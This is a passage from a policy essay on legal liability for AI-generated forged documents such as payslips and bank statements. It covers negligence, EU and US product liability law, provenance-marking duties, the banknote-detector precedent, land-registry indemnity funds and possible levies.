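If a developer negligently leaves out a safeguard and 50 forgeries follow, it may be impossible to tell which ones the safeguard would have stopped. If it would have stopped 20, each loss had only a 40% chance of being prevented. No claimant can then show that the safeguard would probably have prevented their loss, so the developer wins every case. If it would have stopped 30, the chance rises to 60% and the developer must pay for all 50 forgeries, including 20 that would have happened anyway. Making the developer pay 40% or 60% of each loss would give the right total, but English courts have allowed damages in proportion to risk mainly in asbestos cases.

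Even this could weaken the lender's checks, because the developer would pay more when the lender was careless. Suppose leaving out the safeguard raises the number of forged applications from 80 to 100. The lender loses an extra £100,000 if it checks nothing, but only £30,000 if it makes the checks that catch 70% of forgeries. Charging the developer £30,000 in both cases would leave the lender to bear the other £70,000 if it skipped its checks. If better fakes made a new check necessary, the developer could also pay for that check.

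Such a charge requires estimating how much fraud would have occurred without the model, which is more practical for thousands of documents than for one loan. The best evidence of added fraud comes from AppZen's receipts, where the losses are smallest. The evidence is weaker for large loans, because they were already worth buying a template to obtain.

### Treating developers as landlords

One proposal, designed mainly for cloned voices, compares companies that run generative models with landlords. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and customers usually rent access to them. The proposal describes these companies as the cheapest cost avoiders because they control the training data, the model and its safety measures. It would therefore make them liable for misuse by default.

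A company could reduce its liability in two ways. It could give unidentified users only thoroughly tested features, which should protect it from criminal liability but not from civil claims. For registered, paying users, it could keep an audit trail linking each request to its result, which would shift most of the liability to the user. If a user asked for a public figure's voice, for example, the company would still have to notify that person, keep the result for longer and warn the user. After learning of misuse, it would have to prevent users from producing the same content again.

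The argument that developers are the cheapest cost avoiders is incomplete for forged documents, because it compares developers only with their customers and not with issuers and relying parties. In the loan example, the issuing banks and the lender could both prevent more fraud than the developer. The proposal's comparison with landlords is also a weak basis for compensating strangers, because it relies on a landlord's duty to keep a home fit to live in. That duty mainly protects tenants, and here the forger is in the tenant's position.

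The name the lender gets from the audit trail may be worth little. The lender already knows a borrower who used her own name, and a professional forger may have registered with a stolen identity or have no money. Under this rule, the lender could lose its claim against a solvent developer and be left with one against an insolvent criminal. Still, registration might deter the employee who fakes an occasional $100 receipt, and it costs less than compensating everyone such people deceive.

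### Sharing liability for deepfake scams

Lui and Miglionico propose dividing liability for deepfake financial scams between the people who make the fakes, the software developers and the social media platforms that carry them. Developers would be liable in negligence if they failed to manage the risk of misuse and verify content adequately. Courts would decide each party's share case by case. Lui and Miglionico also propose a licence for AI software, but question how licensing could work when the same tool has lawful and criminal uses.

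Their main examples are fake investment advertisements on social media. A forged payslip usually goes straight from the applicant to the lender, so there is no platform to share the loss. They mention a similar case, the deepfake video conference that cost the engineering company Arup $25m.

When nobody can find the forger, the size of each party's share of the fault matters less than who covers the forger's share. Suppose a court attributes 70% of a £5,000 loss to the forger, 20% to the developer and 10% to the lender. If each party pays only its own share, the developer pays £1,000 and the lender bears the other £4,000. If the developer is jointly liable for everything except the lender's share, it pays £4,500 and can try to recover £3,500 from the forger. LawAI recommends that Congress adopt joint and several liability for harms involving AI systems. This would protect victims better but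 make a solvent developer pay for much more than its own fault.

Lui and Miglionico acknowledge that the proposal may be hard to apply. Victims would have to prove which step in a complicated chain caused their loss, scammers are often anonymous or abroad, and courts could assign the wrong shares. They also discuss the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar's idea of reducing a party's liability as its measured safety improves. Lui and Miglionico doubt that anyone could collect accurate data about anonymous scammers, but developers' safety is easier to measure. A tester could send every model the same thousand requests for forged statements and count the refusals. A developer's customers have little reason to care about a published score, but a score used to set liability would affect what the developer pays.

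### Lawful uses, hidden uses and downloadable models

Developers can reply that most people use image models lawfully. In the Betamax case, *Sony v Universal* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for customers who copied television programmes illegally, because its video recorder had substantial lawful uses. But unlike Sony, which could not block individual recordings, a developer running its own model can refuse individual requests. A more persuasive objection is that liability raises prices and makes developers refuse more honest users. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that software has long been implicitly shielded from liability, and that removing this protection could halt much of the innovation it made possible. That would be a large loss to weigh against a few thousand bad loans, although a narrow duty to refuse obvious forgeries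 would probably do much less harm than general liability.

Developers also cannot see what happens to a document after their model produces it. An accountant preparing a fraud-awareness course and a forger might type the same request. A developer can notice an account that makes 40 payslips for different people, but not a borrower who fakes only one.

Open-weight models are the hardest problem, because anyone can download them and run them privately. Their developers cannot refuse a later request, keep a log or close an account, and users can remove built-in safeguards. Strict liability for hosted models alone would push forgers towards open-weight ones. In the loan example, the safeguard cost £40,000 and prevented 20 forgeries. If downloadable models improved and 13 of those forgers switched to them, the safeguard would prevent only £35,000 of fraud, less than it cost.

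### Lawsuits and Section 230

The best-known ruling on developer liability came in *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the death of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and accepted that the chatbot might be a product subject to product liability law (George Mason University, 2026). But her son was a user, and his death was not a purely financial loss. As of December 2025, no court had decided whether a developer was liable in the chatbot cases (Drug & Device Law Blog, 2025).

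Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit against xAI is closer to forgery because it concerns what other users asked a model to make. She sued in 2026 over sexualised images of her that the company's chatbot, Grok, produced. Mondaq compares her claims of defective design and failure to warn with those in the AI LEAD Act. Even if she wins, a lender would have to persuade a court that the same reasoning covers someone deceived by a picture as well as the person in it.

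American developers may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provides. Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content it helped to create. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output goes beyond selecting or organising other people's content and so is not protected. The Court decided that case without settling the issue.

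If someone uses a model to forge a payslip, the developer can argue that everything unlawful came from the user, who chose the false salary and decided to deceive a lender. The plaintiff can respond that the model supplied the realistic layout and consistent figures that made the lie believable. A claim about the model's design might avoid this dispute by treating the developer as a manufacturer, though courts would still have to decide whether the claim was really about published content.

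### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove some of the lender's obstacles. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects, even when someone misuses the product in a foreseeable way. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", which would overcome the usual restriction on recovering pure economic loss. The claimant would still have to prove causation and normally show that a reasonable alternative design was available.

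A lender might not be able to sue, however. The bill defines a claimant to include companies, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A bank might therefore have to rely on an attorney general, though a landlord who personally owns a flat could bring a claim. The bill would also make a user who intentionally misused the model liable as if they were its developer. This would cover the forger but add little to existing fraud law.

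Under a more useful provision, a company that deploys a model could be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. A website that offered a foreign open-weight model to the public could therefore face a claim, but if a forger ran the same model at home, the lender could sue only the forger.

Steptoe still listed the bill as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The competing RISE Act, which has also only been introduced, would give certain developers immunity from civil claims if they met specified conditions.

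The draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm and would change Section 230, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Fulcrum describes an opposing federal framework, under which developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, with a focus on harm caused by AI agents. The act might not cover a model that only drew a bank statement on request. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that deals with hacking. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for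 "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*), which do not include a £5,000 loan obtained with a false statement.

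## Product liability and safety rules for AI models

To win a negligence claim, a deceived lender has to prove that the developer was careless. Product liability law instead makes a manufacturer strictly liable for the harm a defective product causes, with no need to prove carelessness. The European Union recently extended this rule to software. The EU and California have also begun to require developers to mark AI-made content, whether or not anyone suffers harm.

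### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law written with physical goods in mind. Software now counts as a product, including software used over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares the new position of a small firm that sells an app to that of a kettle manufacturer.

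The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither the directive nor the 1985 law it replaces. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Models already on sale stay under the 1985 law until someone substantially modifies them, which can happen through an update or a system's continued learning. Developers replace their main models every few months, so most popular AI services will probably come under the new rules within a year.

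Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Austria's government had not put its bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Victims in a state that misses the deadline can still use its existing product liability law, but they cannot normally enforce an EU directive directly against a private company.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can learn after its release. A developer that controls its software's updates also answers for defects that appear later. Only some kinds of damage count:

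- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally

Several presumptions make it easier for claimants to prove their case. The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds relevant evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

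Suppose an AI system that runs a family's boiler overheats it, and the house burns down. The family cannot explain why the model turned up the heat, but it does not have to. If the developer withholds its records, the court will presume a defect. If the developer hands over records that are too complex to interpret, the family only needs to show that a defect was likely.

Two other rules could help victims of forgery. A third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, so a developer could not pay less because a forger committed the crime. A manufacturer also cannot limit by contract what it owes an injured person, whereas verification firms routinely cap their liability.

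### Applying the directive to a forged bank statement

Even if the forgers in the earlier loan example had used a model that the directive covers, the lender would have no claim, for two separate reasons. Only natural persons (human beings, not companies) have a right to compensation, and the lender lost only money. Under Recital 24, in the directive's explanatory part, pure economic loss does not by itself lead to liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, stating that a company that sells an agent under its own brand must pay for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses.

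| Who suffers | Harm | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Unpaid £5,000 loan | None, because the lender is a company and lost only money |
| Landlord who owns one flat | Unpaid rent | None, because the loss is purely financial |
| Person whose name the forger used | Refused credit, time spent correcting records | None, because no listed kind of damage occurred |
| The same person, if a doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder | Treatment costs and lost pay | Possible, if the model was defective and caused the illness |
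| Honest applicant whose genuine statement the lender rejects | Lost loan | None, because the loss is purely financial |

The one possible claim is worth very little. If 20 of the 100 forged statements used real people's names, and two of those people became ill at a cost of £3,000 each, the directive could cover that £6,000 but not the lender's £500,000 loss.

Even those two people would struggle to prove a defect. Under Recital 13, information is not a product, so the false statement cannot be defective. They would have to show that the model was defective, even though it produced exactly what the forger asked for. Courts must allow for foreseeable misuse, but the directive's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children, which are very different from fraud. The directive also presumes a defect when a product obviously malfunctions during foreseeable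 use, but its explanatory text limits such use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour. A claimant could reply that the public expects a model to refuse to copy a named bank's statement, as the largest AI services may increasingly do. A court might accept that argument, but it would be a new step.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who adapts an open model to make payslips and gives it away is therefore not covered, but a company that builds the same model into a paid service is. Giving a model away to attract customers for other products probably counts as commercial activity, since supply can be commercial even when it is free.

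Courts must consider whether a product whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. Verification software that passes a forged statement fails in much the same way, but neither the lender nor a landlord could claim because the loss is financial.

### What an amendment would have to change

To make the directive cover the lender's loss, the EU would have to add purely financial harm to the list of damage, let companies claim, and treat a missing safeguard against forgery as a defect. Member states cannot make these changes in their own product liability laws, because the directive forbids stricter or more lenient national rules. They can still use other kinds of law, such as negligence.

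Making all three changes would go too far. A developer would owe the whole loss from each forgery, with no cap, and only the lender's own fault could reduce it. Lenders would check documents less and every user would pay more, as under strict liability in the loan example.

A narrower amendment seems better. It would let individuals recover financial losses from a forged document if the developer had left out a safeguard that the law required. This would help the landlord with one flat and the person whose name a forger used, who are least able to protect themselves, while lenders would still have a reason to check documents. It would also tie liability to the marking duties described below. The EU AI Act's recitals list fraud among the risks that marking addresses, so a court might presume a defect when a developer failed to mark a fake. But the amendment would not shift any of the £500,000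 in the loan example, and victims would still have to find out which model made the document.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal would have kept negligence as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed that a developer's fault led to what the AI system did. Both companies and individuals could have used it, for any harm that national law already compensated.

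That last condition limits how much lenders lost from the withdrawal. French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss, so a deceived lender there might have benefited from the proposal. German law, like English law, restricts such claims, and the proposal would not have changed that. It also would not have shown the lender which model produced the statement.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. The recent debate has been more about AI agents that break into computer systems than about forged payslips. A new proposal could still cover both if it included financial loss.

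### Product liability in the United States

American product liability would treat the lender much the same way. Most states do not let people use it to recover purely financial losses, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after eating mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher was not liable. A lender that trusted a false balance would have a weaker claim than those readers, who were severely injured.

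Strict product liability in American law is also less strict than its name suggests. In many states, a person suing over a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. For an image model, that person would have to show that a workable safeguard existed. A court would ask a similar question in a negligence case.

### Duties to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output as AI-made in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026). A later regulation gave systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December (Ball, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, 2026). The duty now covers both older and newer systems.

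California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. It first applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold when it came into force on 30 September (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Output covered | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
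| Who must mark it | Providers of generative AI systems in the EU | Anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California |
| Free checking tool | Not required by the article itself | Required |
| Maximum penalty | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |
| Who can enforce it | Public authorities | The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel |

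SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires the hidden mark to give the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The mark must also be permanent or extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. A lender would need this information to trace a forged statement to a developer.

Both laws are lenient about small edits. California ignores changes such as cropping, sharpening or converting a file. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that the EU exempts systems that only assist with editing and do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Changing one digit of a salary alters very little of the image but changes what it means, so a tool that does this should not be exempt. Regulators would need to say so clearly, because such edits are especially hard to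 catch.

The California law omits text, which matters more for documents than for the deepfakes that lawmakers had in mind. A bank statement that a model generates as an image needs a mark, but one that reaches the lender as a file of typed words and numbers may not. Article 50 does cover text, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text written by its Claude models. But a bank statement contains short entries and figures, which leave little room for a hidden pattern in the choice of words.

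The penalties could be large, but none of the money would go to a deceived lender. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10bn could face an EU fine of up to €300m, or 3% of turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives a higher maximum of 7% for breaching the Act's ban on sexual deepfakes. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the Act's fixed sum and its percentage of turnover. In California, a developer that broke the law for a year would owe about $1.8m if a court counted one violation a day.

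Enforcement has barely begun. *Η Κομισιόν προωθεί τη διαφάνεια σε περιεχόμενο της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (Πιτσιλλούδης, 2026) reports that the European Commission published its final code of practice on marking AI content on 10 June, but common technical standards are still unfinished, according to 凤凰网. Poland's AI enforcement office, the first in the EU to be fully set up, started work only on 28 October.

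### From the model to the lender

A provenance mark helps a lender only if the forger uses a tool that adds marks, the mark survives until the file reaches the lender, and the lender looks for it and knows what it means.

Suppose 30 of the 100 forged statements in the loan example are AI-made and the rest come from templates. If 80% of the AI-made fakes come from tools that add marks, half of those marks survive, and the lender checks half of its files for marks, it will catch six forgeries and save £30,000. If all three shares were 90%, it would catch about 22. Signed statements from the issuing banks stopped 90 in the same example because they also exposed template fakes.

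Few measurements of these shares exist. In 2025, Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% marked their output adequately. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI-made video to eight social media services, and only YouTube told viewers in any way that it was not real. Both tests came before the new duties began, so more tools probably mark their output now. No comparable figure exists for how many marks survive when a payslip is emailed, which is the number a lender would need.

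Inscribe's detection of forgeries dipped temporarily in 2025, which indirectly suggests that at least some of its success had depended on traces that developers could alter without intending to help forgers.

Marks can disappear without anyone trying to remove them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, describes watermarking as a technology in its infancy and warns that ordinary handling, such as compressing a file, can destroy a mark. The document-collecting website discussed earlier, which turns every upload into a plain image, would have the same effect. A forger benefits from the loss of a mark, but an honest applicant would want her bank's signature to reach the lender intact, and a mark is easier to preserve when the sender wants the recipient to see it.

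From 1 January 2027, California will bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering AI systems that do not add marks, according to CalMatters. That should make unmarked tools harder to find, but it will not make open-weight models already on people's computers add marks.

The lender may also fail to check. California requires each developer to offer a free detection tool, but the tool need only recognise that developer's own output. Checking 10,000 applications with three documents each against 20 developers' tools would take 600,000 queries. Software could send them, since the law requires tools that other programs can use, but developers may restrict access to prevent misuse. Lenders would also be sending customers' bank statements to outside companies, although California limits what those companies can keep. A shared standard and one tool that reads every mark would solve most of this.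 Gonzalez (2026) found detection tools missing two weeks after the law took effect (*California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*), and Ball argues that most Europeans cannot access the detectors Article 50 relies on.

### What a missing mark means

A lender should not treat an unmarked statement as genuine. In the example above, 1% of applications contained a forgery before the lender looked for marks. After it removes the six it catches, 94 of the remaining 9,994, or 0.94%, are still forged. A lender that relaxed its other checks because a file had no mark would be worse off than before. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records the bill author's similar concern that visible labels can lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic.

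A genuine document can carry a mark too. Suppose a tenant uses an AI tool to translate her Portuguese payslip for an English landlord. The translation is truthful, but the file may show that AI made it. If the landlord rejects every marked file, he will refuse her even though she was honest. He should instead ask for the original or ring her employer, as the rules on second proofs discussed earlier would require. Visible labels would not help her, because the EU requires them on text only if it is published to inform the public, according to *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI* (Grosereanu, 2026).

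### The precedent of banknotes

Manufacturers have built a safeguard against forgery into general-purpose tools before. In the 1990s, colour copiers and scanners became good enough to reproduce banknotes. The share of counterfeits found in the United States that were made with computers and printers rose from under 1% in 1995 to nearly 40% in 2002. Central banks responded by persuading manufacturers to make their machines recognise banknotes.

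Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings that colour copiers detect. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out its shape in 2002 by experimenting with a copier that refused to copy notes. A group of central banks developed a separate detector for software and gave it to manufacturers, who adopted it voluntarily. In early 2004, users of Adobe's Photoshop discovered that the program would not open some images of banknotes. Adobe had included the detector without knowing exactly how it worked.

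It is hard to say how many counterfeits this prevented. The euro area's central banks withdrew about 554,000 counterfeit notes in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes in circulation. But notes also have holograms, raised print and special paper, and the police pursue counterfeiters, so the low rate cannot be credited to copiers alone. The example more clearly shows that makers of general-purpose tools can block one narrow use with little inconvenience to their customers.

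Several conditions made that possible. Each currency has one issuer, which controls the design and could add a pattern for machines to detect. Only a few designs are current. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to make an accurate copy of a banknote, so refusing to make one barely affects honest users. A small number of companies made most of the copiers and image software, and the central banks supplied the detector themselves. Nobody had to prove that a particular copier had produced a particular fake.

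Payslips meet almost none of these conditions. Employers can design their own, and millions either do so or buy software that does it for them. Accountants, teachers and software testers have good reasons to make sample payslips. The model also generates a new document from a written request, so it may never receive a protected original.

The most important difference between banknotes and payslips is what the recipient knows. A shopkeeper knows what a £20 note looks like and would not accept a note from an invented country, but a landlord does not know what a payslip from a small plumbing firm looks like and may not know whether the firm exists. If a model refused to copy any real payslip, a forger could still ask for one from an invented employer, so the safeguard would protect real employers from imitation but would not protect the landlord.

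In many countries, a few large banks hold most people's accounts, and lenders expect their statements to follow the usual layouts. Those banks could agree on a pattern for their statements and give developers a detector for it, as central banks did for banknotes. A hosted model could then refuse to edit a file containing the pattern, or to generate a statement in a participating bank's name. This would work best against edits to genuine statements, because the original passes through the model. It would help less against a fake statement from a small foreign bank that the lender has never dealt with.

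Passports and driving licences are closer to banknotes because governments issue them, each country uses few designs at once, and ordinary people seldom need to generate a realistic one. Developers could reasonably refuse these requests by default, with exceptions for licensed printers and film studios. The history of copiers suggests that such a rule could spread without a court case, but central banks did much of the work there because they had a strong interest in protecting their own currency. No comparable body protects payslips, since an employer loses little when a stranger forges one in its name.

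## Paying through the state

Central banks helped protect banknotes from copiers, and governments could do similar work for other documents. They could also compensate people who lose money to forgeries, or charge the businesses that add to those losses. Compensation does not stop forgers. A charge changes how a business acts only if acting differently lowers the charge. Better proof of authenticity prevents fraud but does not help people already harmed by it.

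### Insurance for landowners

Some governments already insure people against one kind of forged document. Suppose a forger impersonates the owner of an empty house in England or Wales, sells it to an honest buyer and disappears. Once the land registry, which keeps the official record of ownership, has recorded the sale, both the original owner and the buyer have a claim to the house. If the buyer has moved in, the law usually lets them keep it. Otherwise the registry or a court can restore the original owner. The registry compensates people who lose because of a mistake in the register, whether or not it corrects the mistake, according to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39 rectification and indemnity*. An owner who loses the house for good can recover no more than its value when the mistake occurred, plus interest. If the fraud is discovered ten years later, that may be far too little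 to buy a similar house.

Mortgage lenders can also claim compensation. Solicitors Journal's *Faith and understanding* describes a case in which the lender Swift tried to repossess a home after the repayments stopped, and the homeowner, Rani, replied that somebody had forged the mortgage. The court agreed and cancelled the mortgage. The registry refused to compensate Swift, arguing that removing a forged mortgage was not a correction the scheme covered, but the High Court awarded Swift full compensation. The registry appealed and lost in *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (Patten, 2015).

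The scheme covers only mistakes that reach the register. It could not have helped Dreamvar, because the impostor's sale never got that far.

### What the funds pay and who finances them

HM Land Registry paid £2.44 million on 775 claims in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). Only five of those claims involved fraud or forgery, but they cost about £933,000, or 38% of the total. The largest payment was £580,183 for a forged transfer. In the previous year the registry paid £1.62 million, including less than £400,000 on four fraud and forgery claims, according to HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025).

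Both sums are well below the £5.5 million a year that forgeries cost on average in the decade before HM Land Registry's *Recovering indemnity payments* (2017). Forgery may not have declined, though, because claims can take many years to appear. The registry received nine new fraud claims in 2025-26, which the claimants valued at £6.0 million. It has set aside £43.3 million for future payments, including £33.7 million for mistakes that nobody has yet reported.

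People who use the register pay for the scheme through their fees. The registry's revenue was about £500 million in 2025-26, and it received 4.6 million applications to change the register. Compensation cost about 53p per application, of which 20p was for fraud. The Treasury funds changes in the amount set aside for claims, so taxpayers carry the risk that claims are much higher than expected.

Australia and much of Canada use the Torrens system, which Robert Torrens introduced in South Australia in 1858. Registration itself makes someone the owner, so an honest buyer normally keeps land that changed hands through a forged transfer, and the former owner can claim compensation from an assurance fund. British Columbia's fund pays out very little. The province's Land Title and Survey Authority runs the registry, and its *Management’s Discussion and Analysis Of Financial Condition and Results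 of Operations* (2026) reports settlements of C$7,000 in 2025-26 and C$73,000 the year before, without specifying how much was for fraud. The fund's reserve has stood at C$6 million since 2013, and insurance is available for larger losses.

Ontario relies more directly on taxpayers. Under the Government of Ontario's *Land Titles Act* (1990), the province tops up the Land Titles Assurance Fund from general revenue whenever its balance falls below C$1 million. Payments can vary greatly from year to year. The Government of Ontario's *Land Titles Assurance Fund decisions* (2014) lists payments of C$394,000 for 2006 and C$1.82 million for 2007 on claims of all types that the fund settled without a written decision.

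### Careless claimants and recovery from others

A claimant in England and Wales gets nothing if their fraud contributed to the loss or their carelessness was its only cause. If their carelessness was only part of the cause, the registry reduces the payment by whatever amount is fair, according to the official notes to *Schedule 8* of the governing Act. A buyer who lost a £400,000 house and was a quarter to blame would receive £300,000.

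The scheme has still paid lenders that made little effort to detect fraud. HM Land Registry describes a bank that lent money to a forger while the true owner was living in the property. One question to the occupier would have exposed the fraud, but the registry had to pay the bank the value of its lost security. Lenders that expect such payments have less reason to check.

Other registries are stricter. To be compensated in Ontario, someone who loses land through a fraudulent document must show that they took the care the authorities specify, and must first have failed to recover enough money elsewhere. Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 296/26* (August 2026) adds mortgage lenders' claims over fraudulent documents to a section of the Act headed "No compensation", which appears to bar them unless the lender had already applied. The stricter rule for lenders is sensible because they can check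 a borrower's identity, while homeowners cannot. New South Wales may refuse a claim if a solicitor's or conveyancer's fraud or negligence caused the loss, and refers the claimant to the body that oversees that profession, according to Office of the Registrar General's *Claim for Compensation from the Torrens Assurance Fund*.

After paying a victim, the English registry can seek the money from anyone whose fraud caused or substantially contributed to the loss, under the *Land Registration Act 2002*. It can also take over the victim's own claims, for example against a negligent solicitor. It recovered £112,192 in 2025-26, about 5% of what it paid that year, and £399,185 the year before, about 25%. Large recoveries are rare, but *Fraud cases*, from Today's Conveyancer, reports one settlement of more than £1 million after a fraudulent owner cancelled a bank's security over a block of property.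 It also reports about £500,000 recovered by confiscating criminals' assets.

### Why payslips are different

A land registry guarantees a record that it controls. It sees every change before making it, charges a fee each time and can refuse a suspicious application. Because it pays for mistakes, it has a reason to prevent them. In 2025-26 it stopped fraudulent applications on property worth more than £63 million, and it offers owners a free alert when somebody applies to change their record.

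No single body controls payslips, so a state that guaranteed them would be insuring documents it had never seen, from employers that might not exist. The guarantee would also be easy to defraud, since a landlord and a friend could invent a tenancy, produce a false payslip and claim the unpaid rent. Honest landlords would have less reason to spend £10 on checking with the employer, which catches most forgeries. A general fund would be hard to justify to other victims of crime. Britain's compensation scheme for crime victims covers only violent crime, so a family that loses £2,000 to a burglar gets nothing from it. It would be odd for the state to repay a lender that made a bad loan but not that family.

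The case is stronger for a small fund that pays only people whose names a forger used, since paying them would not make anybody careless. If the fund paid 10,000 people a year a fixed £300 each and spent £100 checking each claim, it would need £4 million a year. It could pay people quickly, then recover the money from the lender that accepted the forgery. Taxpayers would bear the cost only when the fund could not identify the lender or the lender could not pay.

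European law leaves room for such funds. Recital 41 of the EU product liability directive allows member states to create compensation schemes for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable firm is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue. The recital does not cover a purely financial loss from a forged payslip, but it does not stop a country from setting up a separate fund, which some industry would have to pay for if public revenue did not.

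### A levy on images, developers or banks

Suppose that each year forged documents cause losses of £200 million in a country whose residents generate 20 billion images. A levy of 1p per image would cover the losses but deter almost nobody. In the earlier example of the invented $100 dinner, faking the receipt was worthwhile unless the time and money it took the employee were worth more than $60, and an extra penny makes no difference to that decision. A levy of $60 per image would deter the employee, but it would also end most lawful use.

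The levy would fall almost entirely on honest users. If the £200 million came from 200,000 forgeries of £1,000 each, and each took ten attempts, the forgers would generate two million images and pay £20,000. Everyone else would pay the remaining £199.98 million. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing people for the harm they do to others, but such a tax must be higher for those who do more harm. A charge per image cannot do this, because the harm depends on how somebody uses the image.

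The rate would probably be too high as well, because many forgers use templates rather than AI. If AI accounted for 30% of the losses, and half of those would have happened anyway, generative models would have added £30 million, or 0.15p per image. People who run downloaded models on their own computers would pay nothing, and the levy might encourage more people to do so.

A levy on developers' revenue would be easier to collect. If developers together earned £10 billion in the country, a 2% levy would raise £200 million. But a developer that refused every request for a forged bank statement would pay the same rate as one that refused none. A discount for good results on an independent test would correct this. A developer with revenue of £1 billion would normally pay £20 million, so halving its rate would save it £10 million. It might refuse too many lawful requests to get that discount,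 so the test would need to count those refusals as well. A similar discount could reward developers for adding provenance marks.

Britain already charges an economic crime levy, introduced in 2022, on businesses that must carry out money-laundering checks, such as banks, law firms and estate agents, if their UK revenue is above £10.2 million. It was designed to raise about £100 million a year. Medium-sized firms initially paid £10,000 and large ones £36,000, and the top charge, for firms with revenue above £1 billion, doubled to £500,000 in 2024. That charge was 0.05% of revenue for a firm just over the £1 billion threshold and 0.0025% for a bank with £20 billion. The money goes towards fighting economic crime and does not compensate individual victims.

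Fixed charges like these are cheap to administer, but a bank with excellent controls pays as much as a careless one of the same size. A charge on unsigned bank statements would be a better incentive. At 5p per statement, a bank that issued 10 million unsigned statements a year would owe £500,000, and it could avoid the charge by signing them.

| Levy | Illustrative charge | How the payer could reduce it |
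|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 1p per image | Make fewer images, or use a model outside the levy |
| Developers' revenue | 2% | Earn less, unless good safeguards bring a discount |
| Banks, by size | Fixed sum for each size band | Move to a lower band |
| Unsigned bank statements | 5p per statement | Sign the statements |

### Documents that can prove their origin

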